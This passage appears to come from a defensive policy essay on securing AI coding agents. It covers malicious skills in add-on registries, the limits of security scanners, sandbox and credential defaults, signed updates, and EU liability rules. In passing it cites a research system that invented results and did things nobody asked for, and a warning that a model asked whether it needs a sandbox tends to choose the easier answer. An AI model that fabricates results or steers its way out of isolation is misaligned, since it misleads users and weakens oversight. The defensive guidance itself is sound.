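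*MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already ran security checks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal mostly caught malware in bundled files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector mostly caught instructions that gave an agent risky powers. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, and the registry's verdicts partly depend on the scanners, so the study can't establish which scanner was right.

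In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human attention. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of safety, although the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and "needs attention" is broader than "malicious".

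People deciding whether to install a skill can rarely rely on feedback from other users. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 skill listings had no stars and no comments. Of the skills they could read, 85% mentioned privileged actions such as running commands or using credentials.

Banning add-ons would deprive agents of useful skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which carefully selected skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. The booking company could offer a dozen skills that a named person has read and tested. Like its tool servers, these would have fixed versions, narrow permissions and a new review for every update.

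### What a fresh installation should do

| Default | Behaviour on a fresh installation |
|---|---|
| Sandbox on | Commands can read and write only the project and a temporary folder |
| Network off | Commands can't contact outside addresses until the user approves specific ones |
| No inherited credentials | The harness removes tokens from the environment, and the user supplies the ones a task needs |
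| No start without isolation | A missing sandbox component produces an error, and no command runs |
| Unsafe modes explicit and temporary | The user has to name the protection to remove, and it returns in the next session |
| Signed updates | The installer rejects an update without the publisher's valid signature |
| Reviewed add-ons | The agent installs only from the publisher's reviewed list |

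The harness should apply these rules itself. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent that organisations run on their own machines. The paper warns against asking the model whether a task needs a sandbox, because the model has an incentive to choose the easier answer. MuninAI's harness always runs Python in a sandbox with no network access. It starts the sandbox before loading any package, because loading a package can itself run code.

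A missing settings file should be handled as carefully as a missing sandbox. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime does not start if its settings file is invalid. If there is no settings file, it starts with the network blocked and write access to almost nothing. Either way, the user loses some convenience but stays protected.

An alarming name doesn't make an unsafe mode safe. Claude Code's option for skipping permission checks has "dangerously" in its name and can't be used with administrator rights on Linux and macOS. Anthropic tells users to run it only inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, but Claude Code doesn't require a container. The booking company's version should require one and expire when the session ends. An override can also leave some limits in place. OpenClaw has one that lets its sandbox use extra folders, but it doesn't unblock the credential paths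 on the project's blocklist.

OpenClaw's optional cloud workers, temporary machines that do coding work, are a good example of how to handle credentials. Their access expires after ten minutes, and they hold no permanent keys for the model provider, GitHub or cloud services.

A hash alone doesn't protect updates, because an attacker who takes over the download page can replace both the program and the hash beside it. A signature is harder to forge if the publisher keeps the signing key on a different machine. But a signature proves only who signed the update, so a publisher who signs a bad one still passes its risks to users. ClawHub had proposed signing skills but had not yet introduced it when Koc and colleagues described its checks.

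### Reasons for shipping no sandbox

Compatibility is a serious objection to sandboxes, which differ between operating systems and break some build tools. A small project can't test every combination, but the publisher can support a few environments well. Elsewhere, the agent can run in a read-only mode, in which it proposes changes as text and executes nothing.

Lu and colleagues noticed some benefits from weak guardrails. Their system created a missing results folder and produced useful plots that nobody had requested. Neither required access to the rest of the computer, so a sandbox with a writable project folder would have allowed both.

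**User choice** is OpenClaw's main defence of running commands without prompts, which it calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" when one trusted person operates the agent. People who understand the risk should be able to accept it on their own machines. But trusting the operator isn't enough when the agent also reads emails and installs skills from strangers. Users also haven't made an informed choice if they kept the default without knowing there was an alternative.

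The strongest reason to let an administrator replace the built-in sandbox is that the agent may already be isolated from outside. A company with its own microVMs may not want a second sandbox that interferes with them, and Pi's developers fear that a partial sandbox would give false confidence. The harness should still test the replacement by attempting a forbidden write and a forbidden connection before it runs anything else.

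### What the user needs to know

Good defaults can't tell a user whether the agent suits a particular project. The booking company's guide should fit on a few pages and contain at least the following:

| Topic | Example of a useful entry |
|---|---|
| Tested environments | "Linux, two processors, 8 GB of memory. We haven't tested Windows." |
| Known failures | "Often misses missing permission checks. May stop when a fix needs a second repository." |
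| Required permissions | "Reads one repository and pushes to branches starting with agent/. Never needs production access." |
| Supported versions | "Version 3 gets security fixes until June 2028. Version 2 gets none." |
| Security contact | A private address, who reads it, and how soon they reply |

The list of failures should include those the company found in its own tests, even embarrassing ones. Lu and colleagues set a good example by reporting that their system sometimes invented results and by advising readers not to take the papers it wrote at face value.

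Users also need to know how the agent checked each result. MuninAI labels code as "executed", "compiled" or "linted" (inspected by a tool without being run). The booking company's agent could list the tests it ran and the ones it couldn't run.

Developers need to update the documentation when the software changes. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical. The project fixed all those it could act on. This news helps users only if they can tell whether their version contains the fixes. The audit didn't change the decision to leave the sandbox off.

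### Who answers for harm

Most open-source licences disclaim responsibility for the software. The MIT licence, which covers OpenClaw's public projects, provides software "as is", without a warranty, and rejects liability for damage. This protects people who share code for free, but a customer whose data leaks from a user's machine never accepted the licence, and courts in many countries won't enforce a disclaimer for deliberate harm. EU law now adds two sets of rules that no licence can override.

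The *Cyber Resilience Act*, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report after that. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

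Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. They include security updates, a contact for vulnerability reports and a secure default configuration. A commercial publisher would then find it hard to justify an agent that by default runs unreviewed code without a sandbox.

The Act places lighter duties on *open-source software stewards*, organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they have narrower reporting duties and are exempt from the Act's fines. Volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity are generally outside the Act.

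The new *Product Liability Directive*, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, so an injured person seeking compensation has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show negligence. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer can't use a licence to exclude this liability.

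Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data they use for work. If a commercial coding agent deletes a hobbyist's family photos, the hobbyist may have a claim. A company that loses its production database must rely on its contract or on other national law.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's library into a product it sells, an injured person can claim against the manufacturer but not the volunteer.

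These dates and duties come from the texts adopted in 2024, so a publisher should check the current versions for amendments. The booking company also can't assume that giving the agent away makes it non-commercial. Charging for support or using the agent to sell a hosted version could bring it under both laws. The company should get legal advice before release, while it can still change the plan.

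### Whether volunteers should be exempt

Volunteers earn nothing from the software they publish and can't spread the cost of a lawsuit across paying customers. Many would stop publishing if one mistake could cost them their savings, which would hurt everyone who builds on their code. Companies that profit from the software are better able to test it, insure it and compensate people it harms.

The first argument against exempting free software publishers from liability is that an injured person's loss is the same whether or not the publisher made money. Free software can also reach hundreds of thousands of people within weeks, as OpenClaw apparently did. Its maintainers choose the default for all of them, and changing it takes far less effort than having each user build a sandbox. An exemption also leaves a gap in liability when users get the software directly from a volunteer, with no company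 in between.

Exempting volunteers from damages seems right, because the threat of financial ruin would deter a lot of useful work. That exemption doesn't excuse a dangerous default that a maintainer could fix in an afternoon. The case for legal duties is stronger once a project has paid staff, a foundation or a marketplace, because somebody then has the means to carry them out.

### The booking company's release checklist

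One named person should complete this list for every release and have the authority to delay it.

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The package includes the microVM image and file policy | A new user fixes a sample bug without writing any sandbox settings |
| Commands have no network access by default | Connections to an outside test server fail, both by name and by numeric address |
| The agent inherits no credentials | It can't read dummy keys in the home directory or the environment |
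| The agent won't run without isolation | Removing either sandbox layer produces an error before the first command |
| Unsafe modes expire | Restarting the agent restores every protection |
| Updates carry a signature | The installer rejects an altered copy |
| A person has reviewed every add-on | The list shows the reviewer, version, hash and permissions |
| The release contains no company secrets | Scans of the code history, images and sample logs find none |
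| The audited code is the released code | The commits match, or the auditors have checked the differences |
| The user guide is complete | Someone outside the team installs, updates and removes the agent using only the guide |
| The security contact works | A test report gets a reply within the promised time, including during holidays |
| The company can warn users and withdraw a bad version | Staff have rehearsed both, with draft 24-hour and 72-hour reports ready |
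| The company knows its legal position | A lawyer has recorded whether the release is commercial and which EU duties apply |
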